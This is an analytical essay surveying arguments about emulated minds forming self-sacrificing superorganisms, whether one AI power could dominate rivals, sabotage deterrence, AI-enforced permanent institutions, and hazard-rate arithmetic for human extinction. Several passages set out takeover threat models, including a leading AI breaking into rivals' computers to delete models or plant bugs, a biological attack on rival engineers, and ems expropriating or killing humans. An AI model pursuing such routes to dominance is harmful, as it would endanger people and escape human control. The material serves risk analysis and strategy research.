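*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) argues that competition among ems would favour superorganisms, groups of copies of one mind in which each copy is ready to sacrifice itself for the group. People are much more productive at their peak than on average, so an employer could save an em at its peak, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks under an hour. A superorganism could also train thousands of copies by different methods, keep the best and delete the others.

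All this requires ems that accept deletion, and Shulman expects that some people already hold views that would let them accept it. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. An em with a similar view might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening.

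With em wages close to the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage in output would let superorganisms outbid other ems for computers. A country could ban superorganisms, but if economies doubled every few weeks, it might soon fall far behind a country that allowed them.

Superorganisms might also be more willing to fight. Shulman imagines two powers, either of which could completely destroy the other in a surprise attack but would lose 90 percent of its own population to retaliation. Ems who cared about their own survival would be horrified by that loss, whereas a superorganism would treat it as routine deletion and rebuild. If its economy doubled monthly, it would recover in log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 months.

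His example depends on there being only two powers. If there were a third, the attacker would spend those months at a tenth of its former strength beside a neighbour that now had good reason to fear it. Superorganisms therefore seem most dangerous when only two are left. With two powers or three, the retaliation would kill the humans who lived nearby, and nobody could restore them from a backup.

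The same loyalty could help keep the peace. A government could fill its army and police with copies of one trusted em and replace each copy before its views had time to change. It could also assign a copy to watch each resident. Shulman points out that this could protect a liberal constitution or make a tyranny permanent.

He also describes how two superorganisms that distrusted each other could enforce a treaty. Each would contribute copies to a joint inspection team, which would run inside a program whose code both could read. The team could go anywhere and examine anyone. Its members could send only short, public messages, and the program would regularly reset them to an earlier saved state. They could therefore report a violation but not pass military secrets to their own side. If enough powers joined, the inspectors would amount to a singleton.

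Shulman concludes that superorganisms increase the risk of a singleton with terrible values but reduce the risk from unrestrained competition, which could be very valuable for humans. A treaty could cap the waste heat that threatens to make the Earth uninhabitable, which no power could do alone, but its inspectors would enforce only the terms it contained.

### Hanson's doubts about shared values

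Hanson agrees that minds with the same values coordinate better, but doubts that this would work across a whole civilisation. In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, he observes that successful organisms and companies share values closely on small scales, such as within a brain or a team, but much less within a species or a nation. As the parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may drift apart. Finding and removing these differences could take a lot of resources.

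Restarting everyone from one saved em would prevent the drift, but it would discard much of what the copies had learned. If one copy had become an excellent surgeon and another an excellent lawyer, there might be no easy way to combine their skills. The copy with the best average performance could be worse at every job than the copy that specialized in it. Hanson adds that evolution has already selected strongly for loyalty to teams, so making people even more loyal would probably reduce something else, such as mental agility.

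Hanson thinks ordinary contracts could provide most of the gains. Before being copied, an em could agree that each copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. This would take much less selection than breeding total devotion to a group. Superorganisms would need property law anyway to protect them from one another, and applying the same law among the copies would take little extra effort. He accepts that one intensely trained em might supply all the workers in an occupation, and that these workers would find it a bit easier to cooperate.

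His argument works well for the economy but less well for treaties. Shulman's inspectors need to be loyal only to the side that sent them, and only until the inspection is over. Hanson's "safe", a sealed computer for secret talks between ems, works in almost the same way. The leading em clans might be able to unite through such envoys without sharing values.

### How far ahead would a conqueror need to be?

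A power that wanted to rule alone would have to get well ahead before its rivals could respond. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that whether a single AI could do this depends mainly on how far behind its rivals are, how quickly it can improve itself, and whether attack is easier than defence.

The first two conditions are closely connected. Suppose the leader's capability doubles every T months, and a rival follows the same path L months later. At any moment, the leader is

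2^(L/T)

times as capable as the rival. With a three-month lead, it is 8 times as capable if capability doubles monthly and about 8,000 times as capable if it doubles weekly. If each doubling takes six months, the ratio is only 1.4. A lead that would be decisive in a fast race may be worth very little in a slow one.

The ratio stays constant only while each doubling takes the same time. If improvements become harder to find, the ratio shrinks. For example, if capability grew with the square of the time since a project began, a project with a three-month head start would be four times as capable as its rival when the rival was three months old, but only 1.2 times as capable when the rival was thirty months old. If each improvement instead made the next one come sooner, the ratio would grow.

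Millidge leans weakly towards the slower cases. Training a new model commonly takes three to six months, and chips and power stations take months or years to build. Performance also tends to rise by a constant amount each time developers double training resources, so returns diminish. He suspects that the steady progress measured by METR, a group that tests AI on tasks of different lengths, depends on fast-growing investment.

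That progress has since looked less steady. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that the length of tasks AI could complete had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. If task length were a good measure of capability, a three-month lead would now be worth about one doubling, which would be a large commercial advantage but probably not enough to conquer rivals.

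National leads in AI do seem to be short. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, cite two of their critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who think the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this might change abruptly if one country handed all of its AI research to AI. They point out that most leading AI companies plan to do this, and that no government can base its security on the hope that they will fail.

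A leader would still have to turn its advantage into control. The quickest way might be to break into rivals' computers and delete their models or quietly introduce bugs. Millidge thinks that defenders generally have the advantage in computer security, but he suspects that a superintelligence would be a very powerful attacker. He also considers a biological attack on the people who work for rival projects. This would be the most dangerous route for everyone else, because the disease could spread beyond the few thousand engineers it was meant for. Winning elections or buying up competitors would be much gentler, but would probably take too long if the lead were only a few months.

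Even without a sudden victory, a small advantage in growth could compound until the leader was unbeatable. The others could prevent this by joining forces. Suppose there are ten powers and the strongest is twice as strong as each of the other nine. To equal all nine together, it would have to grow 4.5 times as much as they did, or about 2.2 extra doublings. If its growth rate were 5 percent higher than theirs, it would match them after they had doubled about 43 times. The Earth's limits on energy and heat would probably stop growth long before that. But if its growth rate were 50 percent higher, it would match them after they had doubled only four or five times, so a coalition would have to act early.

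Millidge expects coalitions to prevent any one AI from dominating, partly because of how people play multiplayer strategy games. Players combine against whoever is winning, and eventually they tend to form two nearly equal alliances that fight for the rest of the game. Two such alliances would keep the world multipolar, but humans might not survive a war between them. Games are poor evidence that AIs would fight, though, since players lose nothing real by going to war and usually care only about winning. AIs might prefer to divide resources according to their strength, as Millidge also suggests.

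### Did earlier balances of power last?

Political scientists have a similar theory that no state comes to dominate a system of many states, because the others act together against any that threatens to. Most of the evidence for it came from modern Europe. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, tested it on eight earlier or non-European cases, ranging from the Assyrian empire to East Asia between 1300 and 1900. They concluded that much of the conventional wisdom "does not survive contact with non-European evidence". *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) is an article on the same test by the book's editors and contributors.

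Some of the old systems of states ended in a single empire. Qin conquered the last of the rival Chinese states in 221 BCE, and Rome absorbed the Greek states along with the rest of the Mediterranean. Coalitions often fail because each member would rather let another do the fighting, and a conqueror can bribe some members while attacking the rest. In Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a political scientist who reviewed four books on the subject reported that the stronger versions of the theory were untenable given the evidence, though there was a case for keeping a weak one.

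Coalitions of AIs might be more reliable than those of ancient kings, because the AIs would learn of an attack within a second and could inspect one another to check that everyone was contributing. But a conqueror could act just as quickly and strike before the coalition had formed.

History is less helpful on whether humans would survive the end of a balance of power. Conquerors usually had a reason to keep most of the people they defeated alive, because they wanted taxes and labour from them, but machines that did all their own work would not have that reason. A balance of power can also last without keeping the peace, a question that Kaufman and colleagues deliberately leave aside. The great powers of Europe prevented each other from ruling the continent for centuries while fighting repeated wars.

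### Sabotaging the leader

States could also try to preserve a balance by disabling any AI project that was about to overturn it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If a state made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps starting with covert interference, then moving on to open cyberattacks and finally to bombing data centres. They would act before the dangerous AI was finished, whereas under mutual assured destruction nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack. The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carried out AI research with no human involvement.

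*Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that this trigger would be very hard to use. AI will probably take over research gradually, and no single step may seem to justify an attack. Rivals would also struggle to see what was happening inside a foreign company. Inspections would help, but under MAIM, states would obtain them by threatening sabotage, and they can't easily threaten a response to something they can't detect. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal assumes. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, adds that a state might struggle to tell who had sabotaged it, a problem that nuclear deterrence largely avoids.

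Sabotage might also only delay a project. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected about 11 percent of the machines it could have hit. AI developers could restore an earlier version of a damaged model and continue. In tabletop exercises that simulated an AI race, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other, and both kept going at a slower pace.

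A delay may not deter a state that expects to gain a lot. Suppose a project costs c, success is worth B, and the chance of succeeding despite sabotage is p. The project is worth attempting if pB is greater than c. If a government thinks world dominance is worth 1,000 times the cost of the project, sabotage would have to work more than 99.9 percent of the time to deter it. The threat of sabotage would be more effective if the government were averse to risk or expected the conflict to spread beyond its data centres.

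Hendrycks and Khoja reply that AI development is vulnerable. Data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that it's hard to put them underground, and rivals could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting everything would slow a state down, which would itself make a bid for dominance harder. They also argue that deterrence doesn't require precise limits. American generals have never specified exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, yet no one seems willing to test the limit.

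Sabotage could keep the world multipolar by delaying the leader, even if it deterred nobody. A three-month setback, for example, would cancel a three-month lead. MIRI counts the result of the exercises as a failure because it wants to prevent superintelligence altogether, but the result would be a modest success if the goal were a balance of power. But humans might not benefit much if several powers reached superintelligence at about the same time after years of attacking each other's computers.

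MAIM is meant to be temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it would prevent destabilising projects for some years, until states could move to deterrence that they could verify. MIRI would prefer to draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power, because outsiders can monitor these more easily. MAIM would also be riskier in a world of ems, where attacking a data centre would mean attacking a city and its inhabitants.

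### Agreements that outlast their makers

It may be possible for an agreement to hold almost permanently. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AI would make it feasible to build institutions that last for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Most of the world's economic and military powers would have to set up such an institution and give it the means to defend itself. The paper says little about how likely anyone is to do this.

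Governments have usually fallen because foreigners invaded, leaders died, new technology changed what people valued, or their own supporters turned on them. A world government run by loyal AI might avoid all of these. It could preserve its founders' intentions by storing complete minds, which later officials could ask what the founders would have wanted in situations a written constitution didn't cover. If it kept copies in many places and used error-correcting software, it would be extremely unlikely to lose this information by accident.

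The officials would be harder to preserve than the records, because they would have to keep learning and might change their values as they did. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest consulting a freshly restored copy before each important decision, or asking many copies to decide separately and taking a vote. If each of three copies had an independent 1 percent chance of making a mistake, the majority would be wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. Copies of one mind would share many weaknesses, though, and a vote can't correct a mistake that they all make. Giving each copy somewhat different experiences would only partly solve this problem.

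They admit that they can't rule out every source of drift, and that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably pursue the intended goals. They are most confident about a society that gave up economic growth and new technology. Such a society could probably keep its values for millions of years on Earth, and would also avoid overheating the planet.

Rival powers could use the same methods to make a binding deal. They would jointly design an AI to represent their compromise, then give it enough military strength to enforce the deal. No party could break the deal later because none would control the AI. This would largely solve the commitment problem that leads to many wars, and it would effectively merge the parties' most important powers.

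What happened to humans would then depend mostly on the terms of the deal. A deal that reserved some land for them and kept it habitable could protect them for far longer than any human law has lasted, but if it left them out, they might never get a chance to change it. Humans would therefore do best to negotiate early, while they still owned much of the economy. They would also have a selfish reason to hurry, since AIs would act so fast that a single human lifetime might contain many wars and revolutions.

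Finnveden and his co-authors think that if a world has some fixed chance each year of settling into a permanent order, it will eventually do so. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* argues that events with extremely lasting effects, including the creation of AI-enforced institutions, are fairly likely within our lifetimes. A loose balance among many minds may therefore eventually give way to a more permanent order, if nothing kills humans first.

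### The next kind of mind

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* discusses how a singleton could still form after a multipolar start. If ems came first, they might then design AI that could improve itself. Progress would be so fast by then that even a short lead in this second transition might let one power take over.

Ems would have far more subjective time than we do to work out how to make designed AI safe. But clans racing each other might waste that time, just as companies and governments could waste the much shorter time humans have now. Joint inspections could enforce a slower pace if the clans agreed to one.

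The change might also happen gradually, without the ems noticing. Shulman warns that competition could force ems to adopt alterations that made them more productive but more likely to go insane or lose their original values. After enough small changes, they could be as alien as any designed AI without anyone having decided to build one.

In a September 2026 essay that he calls wildly speculative, Millidge imagines AIs that share parts of their minds so freely that they merge into one "supermind". Human brains have to contain every skill a person needs because they can exchange information only slowly. AIs could borrow a skill from a common library when they needed it and return it afterwards. A supermind might run a specialist for every job, and these specialists would be no more independent than the different types of cell in a body.

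Separate minds would survive if independence made them more useful, for instance by letting them explore ideas a central mind would never try. They might also form a coalition against the growing supermind. Millidge once expected AI to become more specialised, which would have made it easier for many minds to coexist, but he now says the last few years have "pretty convincingly falsified" that view. Distance wouldn't do much to keep minds separate within the solar system, since light reaches the outer planets in hours and human empires held together when messages took months. He thinks that if competition were strong enough, humans would be "exceedingly unlikely" to be among the minds that remained.

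A second transition could undo the legal protection Hanson hopes for, because more capable AIs could build new courts that recognised neither ems nor humans. Ems would then be rich owners who could no longer compete, as humans had been shortly before.

Ems that expected designed AI to replace them might treat humans better. Like ems planning for retirement, they would have good reason to support laws that protect obsolete owners. These laws would protect the ems only if the new AIs kept the old legal system, so the ems would have to build the AIs with that in mind.

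If designed AI comes before ems, as now seems more likely, humans will have to make such arrangements themselves, with much less time to think. They would also have to make them more than once, because each generation of AI could design a successor that didn't need the institutions that had restrained the previous one.

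## What does a risk per unit of time mean, and whose time is it?

If each new generation of minds could abandon the arrangements that protect humans, humans would face the same danger repeatedly. Even a small chance of extinction per generation could then add up to a large one. How quickly it adds up depends on how long a generation lasts and on whose years one counts.

### How small risks add up

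A hazard rate, h(t), is the chance of an event per unit of time, given that it has not yet happened. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, write the chance of surviving until time t as

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds).

The integral of the hazard rate up to time t is the cumulative hazard, H, which is the area under a graph of the rate. The chance that the event has happened by time t is 1 − e^(−H). Trammell and Aschenbrenner apply this to any catastrophe that ends human civilisation or permanently ruins it, but the formula also applies to the death of all biological humans.

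At a constant 0.1 percent a year, H reaches 0.1 after a century and 1 after a thousand years, which gives extinction chances of about 9.5 percent and 63 percent. The chance never reaches 100 percent, because the danger in later years matters only if humans have survived the earlier ones. For the same reason, a hazard rate can be greater than 1. A constant rate of 2 per year means an 86 percent chance of extinction within a year. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a 2026 paper that models the danger from advanced AI month by month, points out that a hazard rate is not a monthly probability, although the two are nearly equal over a short enough interval.

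Surviving for a very long time requires an extremely low rate. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad considers humanity's chance of lasting a billion years. Even a one in 100 million chance requires a risk of no more than about two in a million per century. A 50% chance requires a risk of about one in 14 million per century.

### Caplan's generations

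In his review of *The Age of Em* on Econlib, Caplan used this kind of arithmetic against Hanson's hope that humans would live on as the em world's retirees. Ems experience millennia in one human year. So even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating humanity, Caplan wrote, the chance per human year would be around 40 percent. He didn't show his working, but the figure fits about 100 generations a year:

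1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39 percent.

At 25 subjective years per generation, 100 generations would take 2,500 subjective years. Hanson's typical em lives through only 1,000 subjective years, or 40 generations, per calendar year, which gives an annual risk of 18 percent. If a generation is instead the roughly 100 subjective years that an em can work before it retires, a calendar year contains only ten generations and the risk is 5 percent. The estimate therefore varies about eightfold with assumptions about speed and generation length that neither economist spelled out, though even 5 percent a year would be alarming.

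Caplan also expected the risk per generation to rise. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he argued that ems would develop a radically separate identity within a few of their own generations. They would vastly outnumber humans, who would own most of the wealth while contributing nothing to the economy. He thought the resulting conflict could plausibly become genocidal.

Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that he had offered a hope, not a guarantee, but he didn't dispute the arithmetic. Caplan repeated on Bet On It that humans would probably be wiped out within a year, and asked Hanson whether the argument was wrong and, if so, why.

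One answer is that 40 percent is less than an even chance, so "probably" would be right only by the second year, when the total reaches 64 percent. Another is that Caplan's 0.5 percent was a chance of expropriation, which people can survive. He could reply that ems who had taken everything humans owned might well go on to kill all humans, but he would need a second probability for that step.

### One danger, three clocks

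Caplan's argument assumes that danger builds up with the time ems experience. Someone who counted calendar years instead could start from the same view of today's world and reach a very different estimate.

Suppose, for illustration, that humans now face a 0.1 percent risk of extinction per year and that the economy doubles every 20 years. The risk is then also 2 percent per doubling, and 0.1 percent per subjective year, because humans live through one subjective year in each calendar year. Our own experience can't show which of these rates is fundamental, because the three measures of time have always advanced together. They would diverge in an em era that lasted two calendar years, contained 24 doublings and had inhabitants who thought 1,000 times as fast as we do.

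| What the danger follows | Amount in the em era | Hazard per unit | Cumulative hazard | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The calendar | 2 years | 0.1% | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| Economic doublings | 24 doublings | 2% | 0.48 | 38% |
| Subjective time | 2,000 subjective years | 0.1% | 2 | 86% |

The answers differ more than 400-fold. The other inputs matter much less. For example, if today's economy doubled every 15 years instead of 20, the middle figure would fall from 38 to 30 percent.

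At today's pace, 24 doublings would take 480 years, and 480 years at 0.1 percent a year also gives a 38 percent risk. If risk depends on the number of doublings, the two-year em era is therefore as risky as 480 years of ordinary growth. If risk depends on subjective time, the em era is about four times as risky per doubling as ordinary growth, because ems would have 83 subjective years between doublings in which to quarrel, plot and make mistakes, whereas we have 20.

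### Which dangers follow which clock?

The philosopher Toby Ord draws a related distinction in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), between an external and an internal clock that could determine when humanity ends. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and the death of the sun follow an external clock, because their timing doesn't depend on how advanced we are. Nuclear war, exhausted resources and accumulated bureaucracy follow an internal clock, so they come sooner if all progress speeds up.

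Natural disasters would add very little extinction risk over a two-year era. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, gives an extreme upper bound of one in 14,000 per year for natural extinction, or about 0.014 percent over the era.

A world of ems would need two versions of Ord's internal clock, because fast minds would still have to build with machines that move at ordinary speed. Each doubling of the economy would add risk from construction, through dangers such as waste heat and lost farmland, but not an equal 2 percent each time. The first six doublings of energy use might be nearly harmless and the eighth deadly, so the risk per doubling would start close to zero and then rise steeply.

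Decisions follow subjective time most closely. Ems could hold an election, break a treaty or organise a conspiracy without waiting for anything physical. Inventions depend on both subjective and physical time. An em could design a new virus in an afternoon, but would still have to wait days for cells to grow before testing it. A plan to kill everyone might take minutes to agree on and months to carry out.

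Decisions may account for only a small part of today's danger, but even a small part could matter. If 1 percent of today's 0.1 percent risk scaled with subjective time, it would add a risk of about 2 percent over the era, ten times what the whole 0.1 percent would add if all of it scaled with calendar time.

Danger might also grow with the number of minds. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models a civilisation that some number of people or groups could destroy, each with the same small chance of doing so in any year. If such a civilisation had an even chance of lasting 600 years while that number stayed fixed, growth of 1 percent a year in the number would cut the 600 years to about 190. Doubling every month would cut it to about one year. Applying this to ems assumes that every new mind could destroy the civilisation and would decide independently, but copies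 of one em would tend to decide alike. If about 1,000 clans of copies filled most jobs, as Hanson expects, the number of independent decisions might grow very little.

The size of the economy could matter as well as its growth. In one version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the hazard rate is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to the rate. If the rate started at 0.1 percent a year and each doubling added 0.1 percentage points, humans would face a total risk of 2.6 percent during the two-year era. By the end of the era the rate would be 2.5 percent a year, and it would stay there for as long as the economy remained that large and nobody made it safer.

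### Does going faster help?

Models of AI development often separate these two kinds of danger. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), state risk builds up with the time spent at each level of capability, while step risk builds up with each gain in capability. If F is the level of capability, h(F) the state risk per month and k(F) the step risk per unit gained, then

H = ∫ h(F) dt + ∫ k(F) dF.

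Faster development leaves less time at each level, which shrinks the first integral but doesn't change the second. State risk therefore accumulates with calendar time, and step risk accumulates with something much like economic doublings.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) starts from a 75 percent chance of catastrophe during a rapid takeoff of AI, a figure from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The figure covers loss of control, which humans might survive. A 75 percent chance means H = ln 4, or about 1.39, and the paper assigns half of it to each kind of risk. Halving the time spent at every level would then lower the chance to 65 percent, and doubling it would raise the chance to about 88 percent.

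These two figures leave out anything safety researchers would learn in the extra time. In the same model, a year of safety research multiplies the hazard at every later level by about 0.36. If developers could stop for that year at no risk, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 39 percent. Going slowly is therefore dangerous unless someone uses the extra time for safety research, which would make it much safer.

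Em researchers could do a year's thinking in about nine hours, so protective knowledge might also build up in subjective time. That would offset some of the danger in the bottom row of the table. The knowledge would help humans only if ems chose to study threats to humans, and ems have little reason of their own to work on vaccines, for example.

### A rate that falls although nothing improves

Caplan's calculation assumes that each generation of ems has the same, independent chance of turning on humans. But perhaps ems either are the kind of minds that would turn on humans or are not, and nobody knows which.

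Take a simpler case, in which a world is either perfectly safe or has a hazard rate of 10 percent a year, with even odds. At the start, the apparent rate is 5 percent. After 20 years, a safe world has certainly survived, while a dangerous one has survived with a probability of e^(−2), or 13.5 percent. If the world still exists, the chance that it is the dangerous kind is

0.135 / (1 + 0.135) ≈ 12 percent,

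so the apparent rate is now 1.2 percent a year. Nobody has made anything safer. The survivors have simply learned that they were probably safe all along. *A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015) notes the general rule that a mixture of constant death rates produces an overall rate that falls with time.

Treating an average rate as constant therefore exaggerates long-run risk. At a steady 5 percent a year, the chance of extinction within 20 years would be 63 percent, but in the mixed case it is 43 percent.

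Caplan's argument has the same weakness. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that ems are dangerous to humans, and a 5 percent risk per generation if they are. The risk in the first generation is still 0.5 percent. But over 100 generations the total risk is only about 10 percent, not the 39 percent that comes from compounding 0.5 percent each generation, because there is a 90 percent chance that ems are never a threat. Caplan's own view is close to this, since he thinks that owners would select ems for docility and that real ems would pose no serious threat.

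Humans could use this reasoning to learn from a period of peace, but they would have to know which measure of time applies to each danger. Five weeks without trouble would be about a subjective century for a typical em, so it would be good evidence that ems' politics were stable, but almost no evidence about dangers that build up as calendar time passes or the economy grows. The evidence would also lose much of its value whenever a new kind of mind took over, because the new minds might be dangerous even if the old ones weren't.

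### What if the era ends first?

The em era could end before anything happened to humans. If humans face a constant hazard rate h and the era ends at a constant rate λ, the chance that neither has happened by time t is e^(−(h+λ)t). The chance that extinction comes first is then

∫₀^∞ h e^(−(h+λ)t) dt = h / (h + λ).

An era that lasts two years on average has λ = 0.5 per year. On the calendar clock, h is 0.001 per year, and the chance that extinction comes before the era ends is 0.2 percent. On the doubling clock, h is 0.24 and the chance is 32 percent. On the subjective clock, h is 1 and the chance is 67 percent. The last two figures are lower than in the table because an era of uncertain length sometimes ends very early, and the risk this avoids outweighs the risk added when the era runs long.

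The chance that humans survive the era depends only on the ratio of h to λ, so the speed of ems cancels out if both rates scale with it. Suppose em scientists would eventually end the era by inventing a better kind of mind, while em politicians might destroy humans first. If every em ran ten times faster, both events would come ten times sooner on the calendar, and humans would have the same chance of surviving. Faster ems would lower that chance if plots against humans sped up with the ems, but the era couldn't end until builders had finished new chip factories, which took as long as before.

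We can put Caplan's 0.5 percent per generation into this formula without converting it to calendar years. If each generation also had a 2 percent chance of ending the era, the chance of expropriation before the era ended would be 0.5 / (0.5 + 2), or 20 percent. This figure doesn't include the risks humans would face after the era ended.

### Can humans last indefinitely?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that lasting survival is possible only if the cumulative hazard over all future time is finite. If the hazard rate stays above some fixed level greater than zero, however small, extinction is eventually certain. A falling rate makes lasting survival possible only if it falls fast enough to keep the cumulative hazard finite.

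Suppose the rate starts at 1 percent a year and halves every 20 years. The total hazard over all future time is

0.01 × 20 / ln 2 ≈ 0.29,

which leaves a 75 percent chance of never going extinct. If the rate falls only in proportion to 1/t, the total grows without limit and the chance of lasting for ever is zero. Extinction could still take a very long time. If the rate is 1 percent in year 20 and falls as 1/t from then on, the chance of surviving is 46 percent by year 1,000 and still about 3 percent after a billion years.

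*Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) gives a reason why some rates might fall as 1/*t*. Lindy's law is the observation that the expected remaining life of some things, such as technologies, increases with their age. If the expected remaining life is *a* times the present age *t*, the hazard rate is (1 + *a*)/(*at*). With *a* = 1, a peace that had lasted 100 years would have an expected 100 years left and a hazard rate of 2 percent a year. The hazard rate would keep falling as the peace aged, but the peace would still be certain to end eventually.

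The result can also depend on whether safety measures keep up with dangerous technology. In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, dangerous technology grows as (1 + t)^k, while policies and safety tools reduce its danger in proportion to (1 + t)^(−2). If k is 0.5, the total hazard over all time is 2 and the chance of lasting survival is about 14 percent. If k is 1.5, the total hazard is infinite and the chance is zero. If fast minds sped up dangerous inventions while human governments still wrote the safety rules, the world could move from the first case to the second.

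### Will the dangerous period pass?

Ord expects the rate to fall quickly enough. Newberry reports that he puts the risk of existential catastrophe at about 17 percent over the next century and about 50 percent over the long term. These estimates include other permanent disasters as well as extinction. They imply a total hazard of 0.69 over all future time, of which the next century accounts for about 0.19. If that rate continued, the rest would accumulate in less than three more centuries. Ord must therefore expect the risk to become very low fairly soon and stay that way, a condition he calls existential security.

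Thorstad doubts that anyone has given good reasons to expect this. In *High risk, low reward*, he examines the "time of perils" hypothesis, which says that risk is high now but will soon fall permanently to a low level. If the risk is r per century and the dangerous period lasts N centuries, the chance of reaching safety is (1 − r)^N. At 20 percent per century, the chance is 64 percent for two centuries, 11 percent for ten and about one in 70,000 for fifty.

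He mainly argues against the claim that preventing extinction is astronomically valuable. He calculates that if the risk stayed at 20 percent per century, humanity's whole future would be worth only four times as much as one century, because people saved from one catastrophe would soon die in another. So anyone who thinks that the danger is high and that a vast future is at stake must also assume that the danger will pass.

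Ord, following the astronomer Carl Sagan, hopes that humanity will become wise enough to handle its power. He treats humanity as a young agent that could acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that this account lacks detail. Uniting the world would increase the number of people each government protects, but China and India each already contain over 15 percent of humanity, so for them that number would rise less than sevenfold. Thorstad argues that even a twentyfold increase would be orders of magnitude too small.

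Thorstad takes an economic argument by Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they spend more on safety. Risk might therefore rise for a while and then fall, as some kinds of pollution have. Thorstad objects that in the early version of this model the danger comes from consumption, whereas most people who worry about extinction blame technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a device that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could deflect them towards it. And countries tend to underspend on safety because most of the benefit goes to others.

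In their 2024 paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner model technology itself as raising the hazard rate. This answers Thorstad's first objection, and they believe the new model withstands his criticism. The model still depends on a planner who chooses how much the whole society will spend on safety, and a multipolar world has no such planner. A rich em also might not face the same dangers as humans. It might spend a great deal on protecting its own hardware and nothing on protecting humans from nerve gas. The hazard rate for civilisation could then fall towards zero while the rate for biological humans stayed high.

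Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue that faster growth can shorten the dangerous period. If the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, speeding up progress never raises the total risk and may lower it. In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and could easily be high. A commenter on the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, which discussed an earlier version, doubted this in extreme cases. The commenter's intuitions treat risk as depending on new inventions rather than on the passage of time. If growth stopped for 1,000 years, the commenter expected the risk to fall almost to zero, because nobody would be inventing new dangers, but expected a great deal of risk if all future growth happened in an instant.

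Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI could end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage every risk. A multipolar world has no such entity unless its powers create one by treaty.

Without one, there might be several dangerous periods. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* proposes a "Great Filters" hypothesis, in which humanity passes through a number of periods of unusually high risk, and treats the time of perils as the special case with only one. For biological humans, the arrival of designed AI, an em era and each later kind of mind might all be filters. If the first filter carried a hazard of 0.2 and each later one half as much as the one before, the total hazard would be 0.4 and humans would have a 67 percent chance of passing them all. If every filter were as dangerous as the first, humans would have a 37 percent chance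 of passing five and a 2 percent chance of passing twenty.

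## What can historical records say about the rate?

No world of artificial minds has existed yet, so nobody can count how often humans die out in one. Any estimate of the rate has to rely on records of something else, such as past wars or the fate of other species.

### 200,000 years without extinction

Humans have never gone extinct, which would be surprising if the hazard rate were high. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, applied this to the 200,000 years for which *Homo sapiens* has existed at least. They considered a rate almost impossible if it made our survival a million times less likely than a rate near zero would. At a constant rate μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt), and setting this to one in a million gives

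μ = ln(1,000,000) / 200,000 ≈ 0.000069,

or one in 14,000 a year, which is the extreme bound that Newberry uses. With a factor of ten instead of a million, the bound is one in 87,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo* two million years ago lowers that to one in 870,000. Fossils of other species fit these bounds. The typical species of hominin (humans and their extinct close relatives) lasted about 970,000 years, after a correction for gaps in the fossil record.

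The calculation covers only dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk over the whole period, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Nuclear weapons have existed for 0.04 percent of the 200,000 years and ems have never existed, so the record would be the same even if ems were certain to kill us. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate this limit with the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. On those odds, even if only one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk of extinction that year was more than four times their extreme bound.

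Even the rate of extinction from natural causes may differ from the historical one. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh reports the risk researcher Seth Baum's warning that the estimate ignores how natural threats might interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation. Humans who lived in cooled buildings and ate food grown under lamps could die in an eruption that their ancestors would have survived. Unless this effect is very large, natural causes would add only about 0.01 percentage points to the risk of extinction over a century, at a rate of one in 870,000 a year.

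### How large can a war get?

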